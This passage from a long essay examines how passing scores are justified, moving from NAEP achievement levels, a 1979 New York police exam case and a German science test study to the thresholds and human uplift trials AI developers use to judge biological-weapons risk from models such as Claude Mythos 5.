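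The National Academies committee that did the next evaluation praised much about how the Board had set the levels for mathematics and reading in 1992. The panelists represented an appropriately wide range of views. The Board gave them written descriptions of each level, which was new at the time and is now widely recognised as best practice. The documentation included the kinds of evidence that both the 1985 and 2014 editions of the Standards call for.

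But the evidence was mixed. Panelists' judgments varied considerably and did not consistently move closer together from one round to the next. The same panelists' judgments also implied different cut scores for multiple-choice and written answers, and for easy and hard questions. ACT, the testing company that ran the process, and the Board both concluded that more research was needed. The Board published the results in 1993 without that research, after lowering the mathematics cuts by one standard error (the typical uncertainty in such an estimate) and leaving the reading cuts unchanged.

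People can also mistake evidence that a panel worked carefully for evidence that its passing score is sound. Careless work would be a good reason to reject the score, but members of a careful panel can still disagree so much that their average means little.

The descriptions caused a separate problem. After subject experts suggested changes, the Board revised the descriptions, and the published versions were quite different from those the panelists had used to set the cuts. In Kane's terms, this undermined correspondence, because a pupil who scored just above the line for Proficient had reached a level that the panel had defined in different words from those published. Later studies suggested that questions and descriptions still did not match in some subjects, since 27% of the grade 4 reading questions and 21% of the grade 12 mathematics questions did not fit any achievement level.

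The committee also looked for comparisons with pupils' performance outside NAEP and found that the Board had reported none for the 1992 cut scores. Evaluators from the National Academy of Education, a different body, had compared the levels with state and international tests, college admissions tests and the Advanced Placement examinations that American pupils take for college credit. They had also asked teachers of grades 4 and 8 to sort their own pupils into the levels by comparing classwork with the level descriptions. The evaluators concluded that the cut scores were very high.

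Whether a very high level is too high depends on its purpose. The National Assessment Governing Board says the levels show whether performance is good enough "relative to aspirational goals", and many competent pupils should be expected to miss an aspirational target. A newspaper reader who takes Proficient to mean "able to do the work of this grade" would draw a much gloomier conclusion from the same percentage. The National Academies committee found no official guidance on interpreting and using the levels beyond brief statements in policy documents from 1990, 1993 and 1995. Without a clear purpose, outside comparisons can show how demanding a level is, but not whether it is reasonable.

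In 1993 Shepard and colleagues called the estimates that panelists must make under the Angoff method "an unreasonable cognitive task", because panelists have no basis for them. *The standard setting process* (Kampa, Wagner and Köller, 2019) reports that several specialists rejected this criticism, and that researchers who later compared methods either favoured versions of the Angoff method or found little difference between them and the alternatives. These findings are a fair defence against the charge that the method is unusually bad, but a weaker defence of the passing scores, because most of the alternatives also depend on experts judging the questions, and their results could agree and still be too high.

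The 2017 committee nevertheless advised against setting new cut scores. The same three had been in use for 24 years, and moving them would have interrupted the trend data while states were changing their own tests and NAEP was moving to computers. The committee recommended revising the descriptions to fit the existing cuts, and removing the trial label once the questions, descriptions and cuts matched. The Governing Board called the recommendations "reasonable and thoughtful", agreed to study the match, and emphasised the committee's favourable findings about how the Board had set the levels.

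Revising the descriptions can make them match the cut scores again, but it reverses the usual order. A panel normally decides what pupils ought to know and then looks for the score that matches. Here the score would stay and the description would change to fit what pupils at that score can do. The new description could be accurate without justifying the label Proficient. The committee also warned that the meaning of the cut scores might have drifted, since the questions and frameworks had changed many times while the cut scores stayed the same.

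Very little of this affects NAEP's average scores, which would be the same wherever the Board set the cutoffs for its achievement levels. The committee asked for guidance in every report on which conclusions to base on the levels and which on the scores.

### New York's police examination

On 30 June 1979, 36,797 people took a written examination to join the New York City police. Among those who stated their race, 45.9% of White candidates passed, compared with 17% of Black candidates and 20.5% of Hispanic candidates. Eight applicants and organisations of Black and Hispanic officers sued. Under American employment law, an employer whose test produces such a gap must show that the test is related to the job. In *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Serv. Comm'n of the City of New York* (1980), the federal appeals court for New York considered the examination's content and its passing score under separate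 headings.

The city had done a lot of work on the test's content. Officials interviewed 49 officers and 49 supervisors, listed 42 police tasks and sent a questionnaire about them to 5,600 officers, of whom 2,600 replied. They used the answers to decide how many of the 100 multiple-choice questions should test each of five abilities, such as remembering facts or filling out forms.

The work also had flaws. The officers who wrote the questions often did so without seeing the task list, and nobody tried the questions on a sample of people. Thirty questions were supposed to test skill in human relations, but each group of them came with rules for handling the situation, so they mostly tested whether candidates could apply written rules. The court still found the exam "adequately related to the content of the police officer's job". It did not decide whether the exam as a whole was valid, which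 it called "a close question" given the flaws and the racial gap.

The passing score came from a different calculation. The police expected to hire 4,000 officers over four years and thought one in three people who passed the written exam would get through the medical, physical and other checks. They therefore needed 12,000 passes, and the 12,000th-best score was 94. Because many people tied at 94, 13,749 passed.

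Judge Jon Newman, who wrote the opinion, treated the cutoff score separately from the exam's content: "No matter how valid the exam, it is the cutoff score that ultimately determines" who passes. A cutoff with no relation to job performance can reject people who could do the job. He held that a cutoff should generally have some independent basis. The city could have used a professional estimate of the ability required or, at the very least, looked for a natural break in the scores. Instead, he wrote, it "merely chose as many candidates as it needed".

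The passing score of 94 was also especially badly placed, because so many candidates scored near it. The court estimated the typical error at that score to be 2.4 points, and 10,731 candidates, or 29% of the total, scored within two points of it. If the scores had been spread evenly, only about 1,800 would have been that close. The error therefore led to many mistaken passes and failures, though it would have been a minor problem where few candidates scored.

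The case is an imperfect example of a good test with a bad cutoff. The court ruled against the exam mainly because of the cutoff and the city's practice of hiring in order of score, which put a candidate with 98 ahead of one with 97. It also said that weaknesses in the exam's validity and reliability cast doubt on the cutoff.

The court would, however, have accepted a cutoff set by hiring needs alone if the city had shown that small differences in score reflected real differences in ability. Those who passed would then probably have done the job better than those who failed, wherever the city set the cutoff.

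This works because the city had a limited number of jobs. To fill 4,000 places with the best applicants, an employer only needs to rank them, which a sufficiently precise test can do. The employer does not have to claim that everyone who failed was unfit. A licensing board does make a claim of that kind, because it has no fixed number of licences to hand out. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has no fixed number to fill either, so it has to make a similar claim.

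The court suggested that employers who can't justify ranking set a proper passing score and choose at random among the people who reach it. The city already planned to draw lots among candidates with the same score, because more than 2,000 had scored 97 and each training class took just over 400 people.

### How often this happens

The New York and NAEP cases show that reviewers can accept much about a test, or about the procedure used to set its cut scores, and still find the cut scores badly supported. The cases don't show how often this happens. The New York exam went to court because its results were so unequal, and NAEP's achievement levels were evaluated repeatedly because the law treated them as provisional. Few passing scores get that much scrutiny, and those that do are probably more doubtful than average.

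Kampa and colleagues note that few studies have examined the validity of standard setting, and that most of those look only at whether the panel setting the passing score followed a clear procedure and whether its members agreed. Studies rarely compare passing scores with evidence from outside the panel or check the conclusions people want to draw from them.

Their own study is one of the exceptions. In 2013 they gave a 30-minute science test, designed for new university students, to 3,641 pupils in the last year of upper secondary school in one German state. The test was quite reliable, at 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The state's education ministry wanted to use the results to learn about pupils' strengths and weaknesses in science and how well prepared they were to study it at university. Average scores would not have been enough for this, so nine experts met for two days and set four cut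 scores, which divided the pupils into five levels.

The experts used two variants of the Angoff method. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, they decided whether a pupil who had only just reached a level would answer correctly. For more complex questions, they estimated how many points such a pupil would get. After the first round, they saw how far their individual cut scores differed, discussed the differences, and judged the questions again. The table shows how many of the 30 questions, on average, they expected a borderline pupil to get right.

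| Cut score for | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Normative standard | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| Normative standard plus | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Optimal standard | 28.1 | 27.1 |

The questions did not change between the first two rounds, but the score needed for the minimum standard fell from about a third of the test to about a twelfth. The experts saw what share of pupils would reach each level only after the second round, and they agreed on the final cuts in a third round.

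The experts said they had understood the task and that the instructions were clear. But when asked whether they would sign a statement recommending the cut scores, they gave an average answer of 1.22 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Kampa and colleagues say this was because the schedule was short and the experts had to write descriptions of the levels as they went along.

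The experts' judgments also fell short of the researchers' own standard for reliability, which required a measure of the judgments' consistency to exceed 0.60 for both methods and to rise from the first round to the second. For the yes-or-no method it fell from 0.63 to 0.48, and for the other it stayed at 0.42. The researchers concluded that the cuts were "moderately internally valid" and called for caution in using them, which is a generous conclusion given that the results met neither condition.

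The ministry's first interpretation, that the levels show strengths and weaknesses in science, had more support. Pupils who had more science lessons a week were more likely to be in a higher level. At each of the top three cuts, pupils with one standard deviation more science lessons had more than 40% lower odds of being in the lower of the two neighbouring levels. There was no clear effect at the lowest cut, probably because very few pupils were below it. Mathematics lessons had a weaker relationship with the levels, and lessons in German had no detectable relationship.

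This is good evidence that the test measures something taught in science lessons, but much weaker evidence for the cut scores. Had the minimum standard stayed at a third of the questions, it would probably have passed the same check. Kampa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate whether the cut scores were at the right level.

The evidence did not support the second interpretation. The researchers checked whether pupils in higher levels were more likely to choose science at university, using 317 pupils who had started a course and reported their subject. A pupil's level explained only about 3% of the variation in either the subject they had intended to study or the one they chose. The researchers concluded that nobody should use the cuts as a sign of readiness for a science degree.

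They also ran the same analysis with the underlying scores instead of the levels. The scores did about as badly, explaining 4% of the variation in intended subjects and 2% in chosen ones, so moving the cuts would not have justified the ministry's interpretation. The test covered science for everyday life, not the demands of a degree, and pupils choose subjects partly for reasons other than ability, such as interest and their parents' support.

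The check therefore provides little evidence about readiness itself. A better one would follow the pupils who started science degrees and compare how well those from each level did in their courses.

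## Benchmarks: from checked questions to a trigger score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Often one organisation writes the questions, checks them and tries them on people, while another decides which score should cause concern. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a good example because its makers took unusual care over the questions and several developers use it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found versions of it in reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published with new models in spring 2025.

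### Checking the questions

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made the VCT with the Center for AI Safety to test whether a model can solve problems that come up in virology laboratory work. According to Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), the writers wanted questions that matter in practice, draw on know-how that people rarely write down, and have answers nobody can find on the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent language model, reports that virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

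Expert virologists also took the test. They answered questions in their own sub-areas, could use the internet, and averaged 22.1% correct.

That looks surprisingly low for specialists working in their own field, and the scoring explains part of it. In the format SecureBio recommends, each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose each list had five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the expert would get the whole question right about 22% of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that got 56% of the questions right would be judging about 89% of the statements correctly. Its score would be two and a half times the expert's, but its accuracy on individual statements would be only about 1.2 times as high.

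This is good evidence that the VCT measures practical, specialist knowledge of virology. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative about real risks than two other common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. LAB-Bench covers biology research in general. In part of it, models must find errors inserted into published protocols, although a real user could look up the correct protocol. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy often reads like a science quiz.

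Ho and Berg note that the VCT's questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on, so some of the experts' "wrong" answers may be disputable. Beam's developers add that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to help someone through a whole misuse attempt.

### How an average became a mark

The 22.1% was originally a human score. Beam's developers use the matching figure, 21.1% for the questions without images, only as a "human reference" to help readers interpret their model's score. Reed and colleagues go further and suggest that a score below expert performance can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk.

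Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published with the model in June, counts a VCT result as notable if the model equals or exceeds the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5 scored 0.56, and the three earlier Claude models in the comparison scored between 0.47 and 0.57.

Each of these steps is small, and the experts' average is a sensible thing to report. But when people began using that average as a passing mark instead of a reference, they added no evidence to support the new use.

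Mythos 5 scored above the expert average, which shows that it answers these questions better than typical specialists do in their own fields. But Anthropic uses the test for a capability threshold, CB-1, which is about whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Connecting the score to that threshold requires knowing how much of this skill makes such harm likely, and testing specialists can't show that.

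The dangerous level could be well below the expert average, since a novice might gain a lot from a helper half as good as a specialist. Many of the experts must have scored below that average, and a novice would presumably still find their advice useful. The threshold is about what novices gain, so the scores of novices with only the internet would be a more relevant comparison, but Anthropic compares the model only with experts. Each expert also answered questions from one sub-area, while the model answers questions from all of them, so a model that scores 0.221 on the whole test covers more of virology than the expert average suggests.

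It could also be far above the expert average, or nowhere on the scale. Ho and Berg discuss sceptics who think amateurs are held back by a lack of hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory. If the sceptics are right, even a perfect score might not make an attack much more likely. Ho and Berg think these objections have some force but don't rule out the risk.

The average also depends on choices unrelated to danger. If the makers had recruited more senior virologists or left out the hardest questions, the mark would probably be higher. The old percentile cutoff for overweight had the same weakness.

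### Ruling danger out

The best argument for using an expert baseline as a cutoff is that low and high scores support different conclusions. Ho and Berg say that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas a high score is "highly ambiguous". On this view, a developer can use the expert baseline to clear models that score below it without claiming that every model above it is dangerous.

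This works for a model that scores close to zero. But a model that scored 0.20 would also be below the mark, even though it would be almost as good as the average specialist. To rule out danger, a developer needs a score below which the model's help would be negligible, and that score is presumably some way below the expert average. A developer who used the expert average as the cutoff would therefore risk clearing a dangerous model.

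Expert baselines still help readers interpret scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six benchmarks and plausibly matched them on the other three.

Even this comparison has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues acknowledge. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct statement, while Gemini only had to choose a single correct answer. The format makes a large difference. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models both scored 59% when choosing one answer, but 35% and 44% in the recommended format, which requires finding every correct statement. If the single-answer questions have four options each, random guessing would score 25% on average, above the experts' average.

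Anthropic used the recommended format in its May 2025 report on the Claude 4 models, but Ho and Berg found a different mistake there. Anthropic called the VCT saturated, meaning it could no longer measure improvement, because a model had passed the expert average. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%. Ho and Berg thought it implausible that half of such carefully reviewed questions were faulty, so they concluded that higher scores were possible. Mythos 5 has since reached 56%.

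The expert average is now so far below recent models' scores that it can't distinguish between them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) keeps the mark at 0.221 but uses an updated version of the test. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful, and with a mark of 0.221 they don't change the verdict on any model. With a mark of 0.57, the update would have reversed the verdict on both older models.

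### A score of 0.77 and a mark of 0.80

The June card also covers two long-form virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Answers have multiple steps and earn credit in parts under a rubric. There is much less public evidence about these tasks than about the VCT. The partners have relevant expertise, but Ho and Berg complained in 2025 that developers describe most of their private tests too briefly for outsiders to know what they measure. They accepted that some of the secrecy keeps dangerous information from spreading, but doubted that this explains all of it.

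Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. It refers readers to earlier cards for details of the tests, but gives no reason for that threshold in either the June or the September card. It does not compare the figure with human performance or describe what a model scoring 0.80 can do that a model scoring 0.70 can't.

Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other. Two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, had scored 0.81 and 0.82 on the second task. Taken literally, these scores put Anthropic's most capable model below a mark that two of its predecessors had passed.

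Anthropic explained that Mythos 5 gives shorter answers than Opus 4.7 and often skips small steps that the rubric rewards. It did not consider the difference in scores meaningful for the CB-1 threat, or a sign that the model had become less capable.

This is probably right, and it is the cautious reading, since the company could have presented the lower score as good news. But if 0.77 and 0.82 indicate the same level of threat, nothing important about the threat changes at 0.80. That threshold is then, at best, the middle of a range of scores that all mean roughly the same thing, and Anthropic has not said how wide the range is.

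If models can lose points by leaving out minor steps, scores just above the mark are also in doubt. Opus 4.7's 0.82, for example, might partly reflect longer answers that include those steps.

In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the same two tasks, and Anthropic reported that it exceeded the benchmark on both. Compared with Mythos 5, it had gained 0.04 on one task and lost 0.04 on the other. By the June card's reasoning, neither change means much, but the gain moved the model above the benchmark.

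### Marks taken from a ranking

Anthropic has a second threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. One test for it is a sequence-design task from Dyno Therapeutics. The evidence for this test is fairly good. The data are unpublished, so models can't have memorised them. Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and it grades models by the same rubric. Each model makes eight attempts.

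Anthropic compares the model's average over its eight attempts with two human scores, the 75th percentile of the 57 participants (roughly the 15th-best) and the best participant's score. Mythos 5's average beat the 75th percentile for both designing sequences and predicting their properties, and one of its design attempts beat the best participant.

Anthropic says it applies the marks to these particular scores to keep the results consistent with earlier cards and with the way the people were graded. It doesn't explain why the 75th percentile matters. It also found that two newer measures were better at separating recent models, but it set no marks for them and left the existing marks where they were.

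At one point the card calls the participants "human candidates", which suggests that Dyno used the task for hiring. Ranking can be enough for hiring, as the New York police case showed, but how dangerous a model is does not depend on its rank. If Dyno had tested 570 people, the best of them would probably have scored higher, raising the upper mark without any change in what a model could do.

The choice to average the attempts also affects the result. A user who could tell good designs from bad would keep the best of the eight, so the average may understate what that user could get from the model.

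*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, questions whether the comparison with people is fair. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens (small pieces of text), which the review prices at $50. Specialists in the field earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The review estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommends either giving the model a larger budget or showing that one would not help. A larger budget might raise the model's rank, but it would not show which rank is dangerous.

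A related test, on predicting whether altered virus shells used in gene therapy will assemble, has no human baseline. The passing score is what an older protein model scored when applied in a simple way. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten that score.

### A mark that changed and a test in doubt

SecureBio's DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion test has ten targets and several methods, and Anthropic sets two levels of concern for it. In June, a model reached the low level if it succeeded for all ten targets on at least one method, and the high level if it succeeded on every method for at least one target. A model could therefore miss the low level and still reach the high one. In September, the high level required success for all ten targets on all methods.

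Anthropic may only have corrected its description of the rule, but it doesn't comment on the difference or give a reason for either version. The change had little practical effect, since Mythos 5 succeeded for two of the ten targets on at least one method, and Mythos 5.1 for one.

The larger problem is that the test's scores may not reflect the ability it is meant to measure, so better reasons for the two levels would not help much. Anthropic says the automatic grading may reject some valid answers and accept some that would not work, and it plans to stop using the test.

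The table compares the marks and results in the two cards.

| Test | Mark | Source of the mark | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.221 or more | Average of expert virologists | 0.56 | 0.58, on an updated version |
| Long-form virology tasks | Above 0.80 | No reason given | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Sequence design | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people; above the best of them | Ranking of the participants | Average above the 75th percentile | Average above the 75th percentile |
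| Virus-shell prediction | Above an existing protein model | Score of the older tool | Above | Above |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | Low concern: all ten targets on at least one method | No reason given | Two of ten | One of ten |

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic does not present any of these marks as a trigger score. It calls them "benchmarks of notable capability", which suggests that reaching one deserves attention but does not settle anything. In June it wrote that the automated tests gave "some support" to its decision to keep the CB-1 safeguards but were "one indicator among several". The other indicators included expert probing, exercises with people, and the model's strong performance compared with earlier models that Anthropic had been unable to clear. It called the sequence-design and virus-shell tests early indicators, "necessary but insufficient". In September it described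 its automated tests in general as necessary but not sufficient for judging models of this class.

This is a good defence against the most obvious form of the error. Anthropic did not argue that Mythos 5 was dangerous because 0.56 is more than 0.221, or safe because 0.77 is less than 0.80. It would probably have kept the same safeguards if every mark had been different. Publishing the marks also makes them easier to criticise. In 2025 Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for their individual tests.

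If an ability is necessary for causing a certain harm, a model that lacks it can't give the help in question, so a low enough score is evidence of safety. Designing sequences may be such an ability, but a model that scores below the 75th percentile may still have it. A model at the 60th percentile would not count as notable, yet it would be better than most of a group of leading specialists. Ruling out danger would require a much lower threshold and evidence that models below it can't help.

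Calling the tests one indicator among several also leaves open how the indicators combine. Reed and colleagues credited Anthropic with publishing a threshold for each benchmark in its 2025 report, but wanted to know which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. None of the three developers they studied had specified this concretely. Reed and colleagues accepted that there can be good reasons to rely on overall judgment while the science is young, so they did not ask for rigid rules. They suggested that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and revise it as they learn more.

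Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the card for the model Anthropic released in November. He agrees that the model doesn't reach CB-2, but wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". In one exercise he cites, teams worked with the model for 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate has nearly doubled, but without a stated limit a reader can't tell how close it is to the threshold.

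## Trials with people: what measured uplift says about the line

In May 2025 Anthropic published the kind of number Mowshowitz asks for. It came from an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with a control group. Such a trial is closer to the harm than a set of virology questions because it measures what people achieve, not what the model knows. Many capability thresholds also concern help to novices, so a trial with novices measures nearly the right quantity. If any kind of test could show a developer where to set its trigger score, it would probably be this one.

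### The trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, as a hypothetical attacker might. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed, unpublished rubric.

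| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 without them. The decision also drew on outside experts, who had questioned both models and were more worried about Opus 4.

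Anthropic was right not to treat the measured uplift of 2.53 as a pass. At the pessimistic end of both "±" figures, the Opus 4 group scores 76% and the control group 12%, a ratio of 6.3. At the other end, the scores are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 1.3. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8, and it can't rule out a ratio above 5.

That range is crude, because the two averages are unlikely to both be off by the full amount in opposite directions. A better range depends on what "±" means, which Anthropic does not say. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the ratio under three common meanings, assuming nine people in each group.

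| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of individual scores (standard deviation) | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error of the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, the 2.8 mark falls inside the interval on every reading. For Sonnet 4, the whole interval falls below 2.8 only on the first reading, so whether the trial cleared that model depends on how a symbol is defined.

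The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's scores. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8. One of the nine control participants scoring about 23 points lower would have been enough to lower the average that much.

The measured uplift also depends on the rubric. Anthropic had run the trial before, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the uplift as about 2.1. The Opus 4 report gives 1.53 for the same model, under an updated rubric. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, above the 2.8 line. The new rubric may well be better, but a score of 2.8 can't mean the same thing under both.

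### A mark the scale could not reach

The control score was 25%, so if scores stop at 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 4. Ho and Berg noticed that the upper mark of 5 would require a score of 125%, and wondered whether scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic does not give the range. It offers an alternative upper mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means the difference between the two averages, the largest possible value was 0.75. Unless the rubric allowed scores above 100%, no model could have crossed either version of the upper mark in this trial.

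This probably happened because the marks came from an analysis of real-world risk. Anthropic attributes them to "our threat analysis" and applied similar figures to written plans. It acknowledged that planning trials are much weaker proxies for real attempts, which also depend on materials, persistence and hands-on skill, and described reusing the threshold as conservative.

The uplift ratio in practice could be larger or smaller than the ratio on paper, so the ratio on paper is not necessarily conservative. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if three separate stages all go right, and each group's score is its chance of getting any one stage right. The control group would succeed 1.6% of the time and the Opus 4 group 25% of the time, so a ratio of 2.5 on paper would be 16 in practice. But every participant's plan in the actual trial contained a critical failure. If those failures were all fatal,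 nobody would have succeeded with or without the model, and the real uplift would have been zero.

The meaning of a ratio also depends on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 40%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 2.5, so no model could have reached the threshold. With a control score of 10%, poor plans scoring 28% would have reached it.

Anthropic has not published the reasoning that would settle these doubts. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, the company wrote that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates relied on "a probabilistic model". It repeated this in May. The February card also left out some thresholds as too sensitive to publish, though Anthropic shared its full assessment with outside testers. There may be a good argument for 2.8, since a tolerable uplift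 can in principle be calculated from an estimate of risk, but the trial itself does not contain one.

### Novices in a laboratory

People who can write a plan may not be able to carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for a model to help.

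*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

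The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The preregistered main outcome was completing the middle three. Four people in the model group completed all three (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been above 1.

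The other results were a little more favourable to the models. The model group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

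These are modest gains for models that did so well on benchmarks. The researchers had selected models partly by their results on the Virology Capabilities Test, and one of them, o3, had scored about twice the expert average. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts, who write such questions, know which terms to use and can spot a bad answer, while novices often can't. For example, participants struggled to get correct answers about molecular cloning, where the models often suggested the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

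Until someone ran a trial, a developer could only guess how much a novice gains from a model that beats virologists on a test. But the trial supplies only one point on the line from score to performance, for one generation of models used in one way. Predicting how well novices would perform with a model that scores 0.58 would take several such trials with models of different ability, like the stand-in trials in the invented example of a correlation.

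The one data point is also imprecise. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore compatible both with a model that makes novices less likely to finish and with one that more than doubles their chances.

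Taken literally, the laboratory result is better news for developers than the planning trial, since the top of its interval, 2.62, is below 2.8. A different trial had the opposite result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were from the same generation and again included o3 and Opus 4. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They beat the average of experts, who had internet access but no models, on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not using their full capabilities.

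By chance, one interval ends almost where the other begins. A developer who applied the 2.8 mark to both trials would judge much the same models safe in the laboratory trial and probably dangerous in the computer-based one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. If the estimates aren't comparable, each kind of trial needs its own mark.

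The laboratory trial is the most realistic, but that is not enough to give it precedence, because it differed from a real attempt in both directions. The work was easier because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. But a real attacker might have more time, more motivation and more skill with the models, all of which would make success more likely. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

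### Teams working with Claude Mythos 5

By June 2026, Anthropic was already treating its best models as having reached CB-1, the threshold concerning novices. The difficult decision for Mythos 5 was about CB-2, which concerns rare experts, so most participants in its exercises were scientists.

In one exercise on a defensive problem in plant biology, six teams each paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in the subject and three were generalists. After 16 hours with Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams had outdone all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

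Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability and said it suggested that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". That is plausible, but no team worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. There were also only six teams, so generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the ranking were pure luck.

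The other exercise suggests a lower estimate of the danger. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, developed scenarios for a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. But when Anthropic had the plans stress-tested, all of them had critical gaps.

A line drawn at the first plan without a critical gap has the advantage of needing no ratio or rubric score. The results also look stable, since no participant in the trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 produced a plan without critical failures either. But five failures are weak evidence that success is rare. If 45% of such teams could write a plan without gaps, all five would still fail about one time in twenty. A developer who waited for the first complete plan before adding safeguards would also be acting late, since a team with more than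 a few days might repair its own mistakes. Anthropic added stronger safeguards while every plan was still failing.

For CB-2, Anthropic set no numerical passing score for either exercise. It concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold but had not crossed it, mainly because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and had poor strategic judgment. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. A reader can follow the reasoning but can't work out how many generalist teams would have had to win, or by how much, for the verdict to change. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to scale up its exercises with people and to bring in third parties. More teams would reduce the role of luck, but Anthropic would still have to say what result counts as replacing an expert.

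### How much uplift is too much

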